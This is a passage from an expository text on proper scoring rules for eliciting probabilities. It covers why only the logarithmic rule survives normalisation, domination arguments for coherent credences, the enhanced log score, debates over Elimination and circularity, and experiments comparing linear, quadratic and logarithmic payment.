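With three answers, suppose she knows that A has a chance of exactly 0.5 but doesn't know how the remaining chance is split between B and C. The best beliefs are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, added together for combinations such as "A or B". Their expected total score over all eight propositions is −1.82, whatever the split. Beliefs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would have an expected total of −1.70 if B had all of the remaining chance, and −1.97 if C had it.

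### The sense of calibration that follows

The theorem yields calibration in the sense that beliefs fit the evidence about chances, but it does not yield frequency calibration. By the theorem, a forecaster who knows nothing about a long series of questions with three answers should report one third for every answer. If the first answer is right 60% of the time, her reports will be far from the actual frequencies even though she has done everything the theorem requires. The guaranteed score also no longer holds if her evidence is misleading and the true chances lie outside E.

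Because E must be convex, the best report need not even match a chance that she considers possible. Suppose she knows that a coin's chance of landing heads is either 0.3 or 0.7. Landes and Williamson take E to include every mixture of the two, and the best report is 0.5, although she knows that this is not the coin's chance. The report is sensible as caution, since it has the same expected score in both cases and any other report does worse in one of them.

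The result also depends on the forecaster's caution. Someone who thought a chance of 0.7 much more likely than one of 0.5 would have no reason to plan only for 0.5. The scoring rule matters too. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* treats the same problem for the Brier score, where the cautious choice minimises the sum of the squared probabilities. If the forecaster knows that a quantity can be −1, 0 or 1 and that its average is 0.5, her best reports for those three values are about 0.08, 0.33 and 0.58 under the Brier score, and about 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62 under the logarithmic score. If the known average is 0.8, her best report for −1 is exactly 0 under the Brier score but above 0 under the logarithmic score. Both sets of reports are coherent and fit the evidence equally well.

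### Where it departs from standard maximum entropy

Under the usual maximum entropy principle, people should adopt the probability function with the greatest entropy over the individual answers, out of those that fit their evidence. In Landes and Williamson's terms, this puts all the weight on the partition into single answers. That weighting isn't inclusive, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and the inclusive weightings can lead to different beliefs.

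*Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle* gives an example with four possible outcomes, numbered 1 to 4, where the evidence fixes only the average number, at 1.7. The first row below follows from the standard formula, and the last two rows show the beliefs recommended under the inclusive weightings.

| Weighting | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
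| Single answers only (standard) | 0.549 | 0.264 | 0.127 | 0.061 |
| All partitions equally | 0.533 | 0.284 | 0.132 | 0.050 |
| Each claim with its negation | 0.519 | 0.301 | 0.141 | 0.039 |

The differences are small here, and they disappear whenever the evidence allows all the answers to be equally likely and g is symmetric in the answers. Still, the argument supports several different beliefs, when an argument for the maximum entropy principle should support only one.

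The paper favours the standard version because it doesn't depend on irrelevant vocabulary. Suppose the forecaster starts to consider an unrelated yes-or-no question about which she has no evidence. Under the standard version, her beliefs about the four outcomes don't change. If she instead weights each claim with its negation, her belief in outcome 4 drops from 0.039 to 0.023. That is a serious defect in an account of rational belief, because she has learned nothing about outcome 4.

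To recover the standard version, the paper gives the partition into single answers a weight of 1 and every other partition a weight of 1/t. This weighting is inclusive for every t, so the honesty proof applies, and as t grows the recommended beliefs approach the standard ones. Landes and Williamson then add the principle that if a sequence of acceptable beliefs approaches a limit that also fits the evidence, the limit is acceptable too. So avoiding loss leads to the standard principle only with this added assumption, and even then only as one acceptable choice among several.

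### Why only the logarithm survives

With three or more possible answers, normalisation repairs the truth-only log score but no other rule that depends only on the probability given to the right answer. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, studied tests on which students state probabilities instead of picking an answer. For questions with two possible answers, they gave a method for generating a virtually inexhaustible supply of strictly proper rules. For questions with more than two, they obtained this negative result. *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle* also mentions an earlier version of the result by McCarthy, who credited it to Andrew Gleason.

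McCutcheon (2019), in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, gives a short proof. Let the score be f(x), where x is the report on the right answer and f is a differentiable function that increases with x. The reports must sum to one. Suppose the forecaster reports honestly on A, B and C and then considers moving a tiny amount of confidence from B to A. If A is right, which has probability p₁, her score rises at the rate f′(p₁). If B is right, which has probability p₂, it falls at the rate f′(p₂). For honesty to be the best report, the expected gain and loss must balance, so

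p₁ f′(p₁) = p₂ f′(p₂).

If they did not balance, she could gain by moving a little confidence in one direction or the other.

This must hold for all beliefs, so it holds for any two positive numbers p₁ and p₂ that sum to less than one, since the third answer can take the remaining probability. For any x and y between 0 and 1, choose a positive z small enough that x + z and y + z are both below one. Then x f′(x) = z f′(z) = y f′(y), so x f′(x) has the same value, k, everywhere. Therefore f′(x) = k/x, and f(x) is k ln x plus a constant. Since f increases, k is positive. Adding a constant or multiplying by k doesn't change which report is best, so the logarithm is in effect the only such rule.

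The argument does not work with two answers, because their probabilities always sum to one and the condition becomes p f′(p) = (1 − p) f′(1 − p). This relates the slope at 0.6 to the slope at 0.4, and the slope at 0.9 to the slope at 0.1, but not the slope at 0.6 to the slope at 0.9. One can therefore choose f almost freely on one half of the scale and then choose the other half to satisfy the condition.

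### Two rules that normalisation does not rescue

If a rule gives the forecaster a score of x, her report on the right answer, and her reports must sum to one, her expected score is 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃. Each unit of confidence she places on A adds 0.5 to that score, more than it would add on any other answer, so her best reports are 1, 0 and 0. Their expected score is 0.5, compared with 0.38 for the honest reports. Normalisation stops her from reporting certainty in every answer, but she still reports certainty in A. The rule fails the condition even for two answers, because x f′(x) is x.

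Now suppose the organiser pays −(1 − x)², which is the Brier score without its penalty for confidence in falsehoods. Then x f′(x) is 2x(1 − x), which has the same value at x and 1 − x, so the rule satisfies the condition for two answers and is strictly proper when there are two. In that case 1 − x is also her report on the wrong answer, so the rule does penalise confidence in falsehoods.

With three answers, 2x(1 − x) would have to be constant, and it is not. At the honest report, moving confidence to A from C changes her expected score at a rate proportional to 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.09, so she gains by doing it. She continues until pᵢ(1 − xᵢ) is the same for all three answers. Since the three values of 1 − xᵢ must sum to 2, this common value is

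2 / (1/0.5 + 1/0.3 + 1/0.2) = 0.194.

Her best reports are therefore 1 − 0.194/0.5, 1 − 0.194/0.3 and 1 − 0.194/0.2, or about 0.613, 0.355 and 0.032. Their expected score is −0.387, compared with −0.400 for the honest reports. She exaggerates her confidence in A and B and lowers her report for C to about 0.03, although she believes C with probability 0.2.

For other beliefs, the best report under this rule gives an answer a probability of 0. Someone who believes the answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 does best by reporting two thirds, one third and 0, which claims that an answer they give a one-in-ten chance is impossible. An organiser who tested this rule on true-or-false questions and then used the same formula for multiple choice would get distorted reports.

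He can learn only which answer she favours under the linear rule, but he can recover her beliefs under the truncated Brier score if all the reports are above 0. Each belief is then proportional to 1/(1 − xᵢ), so reports of 0.613, 0.355 and 0.032 correspond to beliefs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. He can't recover a belief she reported as 0.

### Rules with jumps

The proof assumed that f is differentiable, but organisers often use rules that are not, such as a bonus above a threshold or bands of high, medium and low confidence. With two answers, such rules can be strictly proper. McCutcheon gives the example of a truncated Brier score that subtracts a further 3 points if the report on the right answer is below one third, and 1 point if it is between one third and two thirds. If she believes one of the answers with probability p, the expected extra penalty is 3p for a low report on that answer, 1 for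 a middling report and 3(1 − p) for a high one. This penalty is smallest in the band that contains her true belief, so she has no reason to report outside it. Within that band, reporting her true belief maximises her expected truncated Brier score.

McCutcheon proves that allowing f to jump does not produce a second proper rule for three or more answers. He assumes only that f increases strictly with the report on the right answer and that honesty is always the unique best report. Like the earlier proof, his compares honesty with moving a small amount of confidence from one answer to another, but it uses the actual changes in f instead of its slopes. Each comparison limits how much f can change over one short interval relative to another. With three answers he can link intervals anywhere on the scale. As the intervals shrink, the limits converge, so f must have a definite slope at every point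 and the earlier proof applies.

### What it costs to be left with the logarithm

So if a question has three or more answers and the organiser wants to score only the report on the right one, they must use the logarithmic rule, which gives an infinite penalty for reporting 0 on the right answer. McCutcheon quotes Shuford and his colleagues asking how one could give a student a score of minus infinity. Normalisation makes this penalty easier to incur, because a forecaster who rounds 0.99 up to 1 must report 0 on every other answer.

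McCutcheon thinks the penalty is fair, since someone who truly gave an outcome no chance would accept any bet against it. He also argues that it is easy to avoid, because even a forecaster who gives the true outcome a probability of one in a trillion loses only about 40 bits, or 28 in natural logarithms. The economist Selten had objected that the rule is too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, which nobody can judge. McCutcheon replies with the example of a coin that has a one in 100,000 chance of landing on its edge or otherwise failing to show heads or tails. A forecaster who puts this chance at 10⁻⁵⁰ makes an enormous relative error, but her expected score falls by only about 0.001. This reply works for averages over many questions, but it is less reassuring for a short test, where one unlucky question can decide the ranking.

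The logarithm makes normalisation practical when there are too many answers to list. A knockout tournament with 64 competitors has 63 matches and 2⁶³ possible sets of results, so nobody could write down a probability for each set. But a forecaster can give probabilities for each match once its two players are known, and multiplying her reports for the results in a set gives a probability for that set. If her two reports on every match sum to one, the probabilities of all 2⁶³ sets also sum to one. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so her score for the whole tournament is the sum of her 63 match scores.

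The Brier score lacks this property, and McCutcheon shows that which of two forecasters scores higher can depend on how the question is divided. One forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in both New York and Tokyo, and the other gives it 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo. Both treat the two cities as independent, and it rains in both. Scoring the cities separately and adding the results gives totals of −0.50 and −0.48, so the second forecaster wins. Scoring the four combinations of weather as a single question, by adding up the squared errors, gives −0.75 and −0.84, so the first wins. The logarithmic rule gives −1.39 and −1.32 either way. Both versions of the Brier score are strictly proper, so neither gives the forecasters a reason to misreport, but an organiser who uses the Brier score must decide in advance what counts as one question.

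## Proofs that some scores need no normalised reports

An organiser who doesn't want to restrict or rescale reports can instead penalise confidence in falsehoods. The simplest way is to score each claim separately by a strictly proper rule, such as the Brier score or the two-sided log score, and add up the scores. The forecaster who believes A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 may then report any three numbers. Her report on A affects only the score for A, whose expected value is highest at 0.5. Likewise, her best reports on B and C are 0.3 and 0.2. Her best reports sum to one because her beliefs do, so the organiser doesn't have to require it.

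### Incoherent reports lose in every outcome

That argument is about expected scores, which depend on what she believes. But some reports score worse than others whatever she believes and whatever turns out to be true. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and she reports 0.8 on each. If A is true, her Brier scores are −0.04 on A and −0.64 on B, a total of −0.68. The total is the same if B is true, and −1.28 if neither is. If she had reported 0.5 on each, her total would have been −0.50 in all three cases, which is better every time.

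When exactly one of the two claims is true, the reason can be shown in a drawing. Each pair of reports is a point in a square, the coherent pairs lie on the diagonal from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the Brier score is minus the squared distance from the point to the corner for the true outcome. Moving a point that is off the diagonal to the nearest point on it brings it closer to both corners. Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, extends this to any number of rival claims, where the forecaster should add the same amount to every report, or subtract it from every report, so that they sum to one. Reports of 0.9 and 0.4 become 0.75 and 0.25, and the score rises by 0.045 whichever claim is true. Dividing by the sum instead gives 0.69 and 0.31, which would score −0.19 if A is true, slightly worse than the −0.17 for the original reports.

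In 2009 Predd and colleagues proved a general theorem about such cases. It assumes that the number of possible outcomes is finite and that the total score is a sum of continuous, strictly proper scores for single claims. Under these assumptions, for every incoherent set of reports there is a coherent set that scores higher in every outcome. Philosophers say the coherent set dominates the incoherent one. The dominating set need not be honest, and not every coherent set dominates the incoherent one. For example, reports of 0.1 and 0.9 are coherent, but they score −1.62 if A is true.

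Pruss (2021) gives a short proof in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*. With two outcomes, each set of reports can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its scores in each outcome. Let c be a set of incoherent reports, and suppose that no average of the points for coherent reports beats c in both outcomes. Then a straight line separates c from the coherent points, with c on the higher-scoring side or on the line itself. The slope of the line corresponds to a pair of probabilities, p and 1 − p. Someone with those beliefs would expect c to score at least as well as every coherent report, including their own honest one, which strict propriety rules out. So some average of coherent points does beat c in both outcomes. If the rule is continuous, the coherent points form an unbroken curve that bulges outwards, and some point on the curve does at least as well as that average in both outcomes,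 so it beats c too.

This proof doesn't require the total to be a sum over claims, so the theorem also covers rules with, say, an extra reward for getting every claim right. Pettigrew had announced this more general theorem, but his proof contained a flaw. Nielsen and Pruss each found a correct proof.

The theorem needs something like continuity. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, describes a strictly proper rule for two outcomes that jumps when the belief in A passes one half. On one side of the jump the scores are about 1.71 if A is true and 0.71 if B is true, and on the other side they are reversed. Suppose we extend this rule to give some incoherent report a score of 1.2 in both outcomes. Every honest forecaster expects at least 1.207 from her own report, so the extended rule is still strictly proper. But no coherent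 report scores more than 1.2 in both outcomes, so none dominates the incoherent one. Pruss proves that, when all scores are finite, gaps of this kind in the outer edge of the coherent scores are the only obstacle. Some discontinuous rules have no such gap, and the theorem holds for them too.

### The enhanced log score

Pettigrew proposes a different charge. His enhanced log score is ln x − x if the claim is true and −x if it is false. It is the truth-only log score with a fee of x added, which the forecaster pays whether or not the claim is true. Her expected score is

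p(ln x − x) − (1 − p)x = p ln x − x.

The derivative is p/x − 1, which is positive when x is below p and negative when x is above it, so her best report is x = p. At p = 0.6, the expected score is −0.906 for an honest report, −0.963 for a report of 0.9 and −1 for a report of 1.

With natural logarithms, the fee must be exactly one point per unit of confidence. At a rate of k points, the best report is p/k (or 1, if p/k is higher), so a fee of two points would make her report half of what she believes. If the organiser scores in bits, using logarithms to base 2, the fee must be about 1.44 points.

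Over a partition, the rule subtracts every report and adds the logarithm of the report on the true claim. The total score is therefore ln x − s, where x is the report on the true claim and s is the sum of all the reports. If the reports sum to one, this is the logarithmic score minus one, so the two rules rank forecasters with normalised reports identically.

If the reports don't sum to one, dividing them by their sum, s, improves the forecaster's score in every outcome. The logarithm falls by ln s and the fee by s − 1, so the net gain is s − 1 − ln s. This is positive unless s is 1, by the same fact about logarithms that proves Gibbs' inequality. For example, if exactly one of two answers is true, reports of 0.8 and 0.8 score −1.82, while 0.5 and 0.5 score −1.69. Under the Brier score, dividing by the sum doesn't always improve the score in every outcome.

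Pettigrew was looking for a rule that would also explain how beliefs should change. Suppose the forecaster learns that C is false. The standard advice is to conditionalise, which means setting C to 0 and scaling up the other beliefs in proportion, so that 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.625 and 0.375. Pettigrew and Leitgeb had earlier proposed choosing the new beliefs that have the best expected score by the lights of the old ones, out of all those that respect the evidence. Under the Brier score, this method splits C's 0.2 equally and gives 0.6 and 0.4. Under the enhanced log score it gives 0.625 and 0.375. (A report of exactly 0 on C would have an expected score of minus infinity, so Pettigrew lets that report shrink towards 0 and takes the limit.)

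Pettigrew proves that the enhanced log score is essentially the only strictly proper rule for single claims that always agrees with conditionalisation in this way. A short argument shows why for smooth rules. The slope of the expected score for one claim has the form (p − x)w(x), where p is the belief, x is the report and w is positive. For the Brier score w(x) is 2, for the two-sided log score it is 1/(x(1 − x)), and for the enhanced log score it is 1/x. At the best permitted reports, moving a little confidence between A and B cannot improve the expected score, so (p − x)w(x) has the same value for both. If the new reports are the old beliefs multiplied by a common factor, then p − x is proportional to x, so x w(x) also has the same value for both. This must hold for all beliefs, so x w(x) is constant and w(x) is a constant divided by x. Pettigrew credits Jürgen Landes with identifying the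 same rule in 2015 for a different purpose.

The rule is a fairly weak deterrent to overconfidence. A forecaster loses one point for reporting 1 on a falsehood, but infinitely many for reporting 0 on a truth. If she is 95% sure and reports 1, she lowers her expected score by only 0.0013, about half of what she would lose under the Brier score.

### Scores that ignore the scale

Inflating reports also gains nothing if the score depends only on their ratios, as it does under the non-logarithmic local rules. The spherical score, for example, divides the report on the true answer by the square root of the sum of the squared reports. If a forecaster reports 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that square root is 0.616, and she scores 0.81, 0.49 or 0.32 depending on which answer is right. She would get the same scores by reporting 1, 0.6 and 0.4.

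If we treat her reports and her beliefs as two arrows, her expected score is the length of the belief arrow times the cosine of the angle between them. The score is highest when the arrows point the same way, which happens when her reports are proportional to her beliefs. The table gives expected scores for the forecaster with beliefs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The Brier and enhanced log figures are totals over the three answers.

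| Reports on A, B and C | Brier | Enhanced log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (honest) | −0.62 | −2.03 | 0.616 |
| 1, 0.6, 0.4 | −1.00 | −2.34 | 0.616 |
| 1, 1, 1 | −2.00 | −3.00 | 0.577 |

Statisticians value this property because normalising can be hard. *Proper Local Scoring Rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012) studies forecasts of continuous quantities, given as density curves. It constructs scores from the curve's height and derivatives at the observed value, and these scores also ignore the curve's scale. In one example, some observations from a normal distribution are lost at a rate that depends on their value. Scaling the resulting curve to an area of one requires an awkward integral, but the paper's method estimates the original mean by a simple formula without it.

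This property is a drawback for an organiser who wants to read the reports as probabilities, because someone still has to divide them by their sum. It also rules out a domination argument for coherence, since reports of 1, 0.6 and 0.4 score the same as the honest ones in every outcome. If a person reports only on her own answer, the spherical score is 1 when she is right and 0 when she is wrong, whatever positive number she states.

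### When clearing a suspect lowers the score

Scoring rules that penalise confidence in falsehoods can give someone a worse score after she learns something true. Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, imagine a detective with three suspects, Tom, Dick and Harry. Tom is guilty, but the detective gives them probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. She then finds evidence that clears Harry and has no bearing on the other two. Conditionalising changes her probabilities to 1/4, 3/4 and 0, and her Brier score falls from −1.10 to −1.13. Her probability for Tom has risen, but the penalty for her greater confidence in Dick outweighs this.

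With more suspects, the detective's score can fall many times in a row. If she thinks each innocent suspect is three times as likely to have done it as the guilty one, her score drops every time she clears someone, until she clears the last innocent suspect and it jumps to 0. Lewis and Fallis argue that much of science proceeds by eliminating false hypotheses, so eliminating one in this way should never lower a measure of accuracy. They call this requirement Elimination.

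Lewis and Fallis accept that conditionalising has the best expected score under every strictly proper rule. But they object that a rule which violates Elimination doesn't measure accuracy, so its expected value is no reason to do anything. The ordinary logarithmic and spherical scores satisfy Elimination over a partition, but they don't yield the domination theorem. The rules that do yield it, which add two-sided scores over all claims, violate Elimination. With starting probabilities of 1/13, 6/13 and 6/13, for example, clearing Harry lowers the two-sided log score from −3.80 to −3.89. Lewis and Fallis conclude that no known rule supports both coherence and conditionalisation.

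They also prove that the failure affects every additive, continuous and strictly proper rule that is symmetric, meaning that the score for a claim depends only on how far the report is from the truth. Write f(d) for the score at distance d. Someone who believes a claim to degree 0.5 must expect a better score from reporting 0.5 than from reporting 1, so f(0.5) is greater than the average of f(0) and f(1). Two falsehoods reported at 0.5 each therefore score more than one reported at 1 and another at 0. Suppose a detective is almost certain that Tom is innocent and suspects Dick and Harry equally. If Tom is in fact guilty, she lowers her score by clearing Harry and shifting her suspicion to Dick.

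The enhanced log score isn't symmetric, so this proof doesn't apply to it. It also meets the challenge on the three suspects alone. There it equals the logarithmic score minus one, and in the first example it rises from −2.95 to −2.39 when the detective clears Harry. It is also additive, continuous and strictly proper, so every set of reports on the suspects that doesn't sum to one is dominated.

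The answer doesn't extend to reports on combinations such as "Tom or Harry", which an argument for the full probability axioms has to include. Over all eight propositions, the fees for coherent reports total 4, because the reports on each claim and its negation sum to one. The rest of the score is the sum of the logarithms of the reports on the true propositions. In the example with 1/13, 6/13 and 6/13, that sum again falls from −3.80 to −3.89, so the enhanced log score falls from −7.80 to −7.89. If the combinations are given less weight, the same problem arises for detectives who start with an even lower probability for Tom.

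One could also use these figures to defend the rule. "Tom or Harry" is true, but when the detective clears Harry, her probability for it falls from 7/13 to 1/7. She has become more accurate about Tom but less accurate about "Tom or Harry", so it isn't obvious that her beliefs as a whole have improved.

Park's *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness* questions the principle itself. Lewis and Fallis treat the evidence as neutral between Tom and Dick because both probabilities rise by the same factor, 7/4. Measured by differences, Tom gains 0.11 and Dick 0.32, so the evidence favours Dick, the wrong man. Park proves that neither the Brier score nor the two-sided log score ever falls when the probability of the truth rises by at least as much, measured by differences, as that of any falsehood. The spherical score can fall under the same condition. For example, when probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and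 0.1 become 0.75, 0.25 and 0 and the first answer is right, it drops from 0.953 to 0.949.

To show that ratios can mislead, Park describes a card drawn from a shuffled deck and a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning. The card is a heart and the ticket wins. Learning that the card isn't black doubles the probability of a heart and a winning ticket, from 1/400 to 1/200. It also doubles the probability of a diamond, from 1/4 to 1/2. Park doubts that this is clearly progress. The Brier score falls from −1.369 to −1.485, but if the ticket had an even chance of winning, it would rise from −1.094 to −0.875.

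Park's reply shows that Elimination is less obvious than it looks, but it doesn't establish that differences are the right measure. Conditionalising preserves ratios, so anyone who updates that way has some reason to call evidence neutral when the ratios stay the same. Park also offers a weaker version of Elimination which every strictly proper rule satisfies, but it applies only when the remaining answers were equally likely to begin with, so it doesn't cover the detective. The dispute is about whether a score measures progress, and it doesn't affect the proofs of honest reporting. But it matters to an organiser who compares a forecaster's scores before and after she receives evidence, because her Brier score can fall when she has made no mistake.

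### The charge of circularity

Norton objects that the domination argument assumes what it sets out to prove. The definition of strict propriety takes the standpoint of someone whose beliefs are probabilities, so it already treats those as the beliefs to protect. He adds that a strictly proper rule can reward people for misreporting beliefs that aren't probabilities. Suppose someone believes each of two rival answers to degree 0.8 and weights the score in each outcome by her belief in it. Under the Brier score she does best to report 0.5 and 0.5. (If she instead works out each claim separately, with weights of 0.8 for true and 0.2 for false, her best report is 0.8, so the result depends on how an incoherent person forms expectations.)

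He also shows that the choice of rule matters. If the organiser replaces the squares in the Brier score with cubes, and there are five possible answers, reports of one third on each score −0.44 whichever is right. The coherent reports of one fifth score worse, at −0.54. With three or more answers, any exponent other than 2 lets some incoherent reports beat coherent ones in this way.

For exponents above 1, Norton's own algebra suggests the reply that undominated reports are probabilities written on a different scale. His equation for these reports is equivalent to requiring that they sum to one after the same transformation is applied to each. With an exponent of 3, the transformation turns one third into one fifth, and one third is also the best report for someone who believes a claim to degree one fifth. The reply doesn't work for absolute error, where the exponent is 1. As the Stanford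 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* points out, reports of 0 on each of three answers then score −1 in every outcome, while reports of one third score −1.33. A defender of coherence needs an independent reason to reject such rules.

Pruss strengthens the charge in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*. People usually defend propriety by saying that reasonable beliefs shouldn't give their holder reason to replace them without new evidence. Someone who thinks that some incoherent beliefs are reasonable will want this to hold for those beliefs too. Pruss describes a way for such a person to form expectations, which Norton had doubted was possible. She starts with an option's lowest payoff. For each higher payoff, she adds the increase over the next lower one, multiplied by her degree of belief that she will get at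 least the higher payoff. If she believes each of two rival answers to degree 0.3, a bet that pays 10 on the first and nothing on the second is worth 3 to her. As long as she never believes a claim more strongly than something it implies, this method never leads her to prefer an option that pays less in every outcome.

No rule can both protect her reports and satisfy the domination theorem. Under the Brier score, her reports of 0.3 and 0.3 score −0.58 whichever answer is right, while 0.5 and 0.5 score −0.50, so by her own method she should switch. If she thinks her beliefs are reasonable, she will reject the rule. Pruss shows that every bounded proper rule for coherent beliefs can be extended to protect hers as well, so she has other rules to choose from. The proofs by Nielsen and Pruss don't work against her because they still assume strict propriety, although they drop the assumption that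 scores add up, which Norton had also criticised.

The best available answer derives strict propriety from another condition, the Calibration Test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Williams and Pettigrew. The test requires that, when someone must give the same report to every claim in a set, the most accurate report is the share of the claims that are true. If two claims out of three are true, it should be two thirds. If k claims out of n are true, the total score for a common report x is k S(x,1) + (n − k) S(x,0), which is n times the expected score of someone who believes a single claim to degree k/n. The test therefore constrains scores as strict propriety does, but it refers only to counts of true claims and not to anyone's expectations. Williams and Pettigrew prove that an additive and continuous rule passes the test exactly when it is strictly proper.

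A critic can still object that, although shares of true claims add up as probabilities do, a degree of belief need not match a share. Joyce's alternative defence faces a similar difficulty. He argues that any set of probabilities could be the known chances and would then be the only reasonable thing to believe, so no acceptable rule should let another report dominate it. Hájek replies that some claims, such as claims about the chances themselves, may not have chances.

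These objections count against the argument that all rational belief must be coherent, and Pruss concludes that the accuracy arguments give that claim only modest support. The objections have much less force against an organiser who asks for a percentage and has told everyone to read "80%" as "true in 80% of such cases", because he has already chosen the scale that the Calibration Test describes. Norton himself calls strictly proper rules benign when they are used to draw out probabilities, because everyone involved has then agreed that the reports are probabilities.

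## Experiments on how people report under proper and improper scores

Under the linear rule, a forecaster who thinks her answer is more likely right than wrong does best by reporting certainty. That proof assumes she wants the highest average payment and can see which report earns it. Economists have tested whether people behave this way by paying them for forecasts under different rules. People do give more extreme forecasts under the linear rule, but the effect can take time to appear, and many stop short of the best report.

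### Forty forecasts under two rules

Nelson and Bessler (1989), in *Subjective Probabilities and Scoring Rules*, screened their subjects for linear utility, which means that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much she has already earned in the experiment. Only those who passed made forecasts. *Probability elicitation and the formation of expectations* (Nelson, 1987), a dissertation that Bessler supervised, details what appears to be the same experiment. Eight subjects forecast under a quadratic rule and eight under a linear rule. In each of 40 periods, they gave probabilities for the next value of a series.

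The theory predicts "tighter" forecasts under the linear rule, with probability concentrated on fewer values. The linear group's forecasts were significantly tighter over all 40 periods but did not differ significantly over the first 15. Nelson infers that people need training or feedback before they behave as predicted.

He also suggests that the linear rule may be the better choice when an organiser needs only a few forecasts, because people understand it easily. The evidence for this is weak, because with eight people per rule the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in the early periods. An organiser also can't know when a particular forecaster will notice that exaggerating improves the expected score. The result shows that people moved towards tighter forecasts, but not whether anyone reached the degenerate optimum of complete certainty.

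### Three rules compared

Palfrey and Wang (2009), in *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, compared linear, quadratic and logarithmic payment among 48 Princeton students, 16 for each rule. The students first played ten rounds of a game in which two players each choose green or red. They then watched rounds that other people had played in an earlier experiment by Nyarko and Schotter, and forecast one player's next choice. Each student forecast 35 choices and learned the actual choice after each one. (They could revise each forecast after seeing those of three other students, but the figures below come from the first forecasts.)

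The forecasts for green and red had to sum to 100%, so the logarithmic rule was proper. Because that rule gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of 0% on the colour that came up, Palfrey and Wang allowed only forecasts from 10% to 90% under all three rules. The best report under the linear rule was therefore 90% for the likelier colour. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows how often the student's favoured colour came up when the forecast was 10% or 90%.

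| Payment rule | Average distance from 50% | Forecasts at 10% or 90% | Favoured colour came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 19.4 points | 33.2% | 43% of 186 |
| Quadratic | 16.4 points | 19.6% | about 59% of 110 |
| Logarithmic | 10.2 points | 2.5% | 50% of 14 |

The linear rule produced the most extreme forecasts, as the theory predicts, but only a third of the forecasts under that rule were at the limits. About 30% of forecasts under each rule were exactly 50%, so more than a third of those under the linear rule were between 50% and one of the limits. A forecaster who cares only about average payment has no reason to report such a value unless she thinks the colours are equally likely.

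Palfrey and Wang also measured how the actual choices varied with the forecasts. If forecasts are perfectly calibrated, green becomes one point more frequent for each extra point of confidence in green. The estimated increase was 0.30 points under the quadratic rule and 0.31 under the logarithmic rule. Under the linear rule, green became an estimated 0.17 points less frequent. They conclude that proper rules give better calibrated forecasts.

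Exaggeration can't be the whole explanation, because a forecaster who exaggerates still favours the same colour, and in the linear group's boldest forecasts the players chose the favoured colour less than half the time. That group was also worse at guessing, though with 16 students per rule this may have been chance. The players the students watched chose green about half the time, so there was little to predict.

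The proper rules did not ensure good calibration either. When Palfrey and Wang let another group use the whole scale under the quadratic rule, the average distance from 50% rose to 23.8 points, almost the same as for the original players. Nyarko and Schotter had also rewarded those players' forecasts by a quadratic rule, yet the forecasts had almost no relation to what the players' opponents did.

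Theory also doesn't explain why the quadratic rule led to more extreme forecasts than the logarithmic one, since honest reports are best under both. Palfrey and Wang leave this open, but suggest that people may have avoided the limits under the logarithmic rule because they wanted to avoid losses. A 90% forecast that failed under that rule scored −0.04, the only negative score possible under any of the three rules. But this wouldn't explain why the forecasts were also less extreme across the rest of the scale.

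### How risk aversion moves the best report

Under a strictly proper rule, people maximise their average payment by reporting honestly, but they may care about more than the average. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure of her answer and reports confidence x. The organiser pays her 100(1 − (1 − x)²) dollars if the answer is right and 100(1 − x²) dollars if it is wrong. This is the Brier score with a constant added, in units of $100.

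Now suppose she is risk averse, so each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before. We can represent this by valuing a payment at its square root.

| Report x | Payment if right | Payment if wrong | Average payment | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $75.00 | $75.00 | $75.00 | 8.66 |
| 0.70 | $91.00 | $51.00 | $83.00 | 9.06 |
| 0.74 | $93.24 | $45.24 | $83.64 | 9.07 |
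| 0.80 (honest) | $96.00 | $36.00 | $84.00 | 9.04 |
| 0.90 | $99.00 | $19.00 | $83.00 | 8.83 |

If she lowers her report from 0.8 to 0.7, she gives up $5 when she is right and gains $15 when she is wrong. Measured by the square roots of her payments, the loss is 0.26 and the gain is 1.14. Weighted by her probabilities, the loss is 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.21 and the gain is 0.2 × 1.14 = 0.23, so she prefers 0.7 to the honest report. Her best report is about 0.74. If her belief were 0.6, her best report would be about 0.58, a much smaller change. The more risk averse she is, the closer she moves to 0.5, where she receives $75 whether she is right or wrong.

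The size of the effect depends on what she counts as her money. In the example, she counts only the payment for this forecast. If she also counted large savings, an extra dollar would be worth nearly the same to her whatever the payment, and her best report would be very close to 0.8.

Risk aversion also changes the best report under the linear rule, but it can make reports more honest. Palfrey and Wang's version pays in proportion to the report x if the answer is right and 1 − x if it is wrong. A forecaster who values money by its square root maximises p√x + (1 − p)√(1 − x) by choosing x so that x/(1 − x) = (p/(1 − p))². With a belief of 0.8 she reports 0.94, and with a belief of 0.6 she reports 0.69. If she values money by its logarithm, her expected value is the two-sided log score plus a constant, and she reports exactly what she believes.

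The students who gave intermediate forecasts under Palfrey and Wang's linear rule may have known which report paid the most on average but avoided it because of the risk. Nelson and Bessler's screening makes that explanation less likely for their subjects, whose slow start seems more likely to reflect a failure to recognise the best report.

### Paying in chances of a prize

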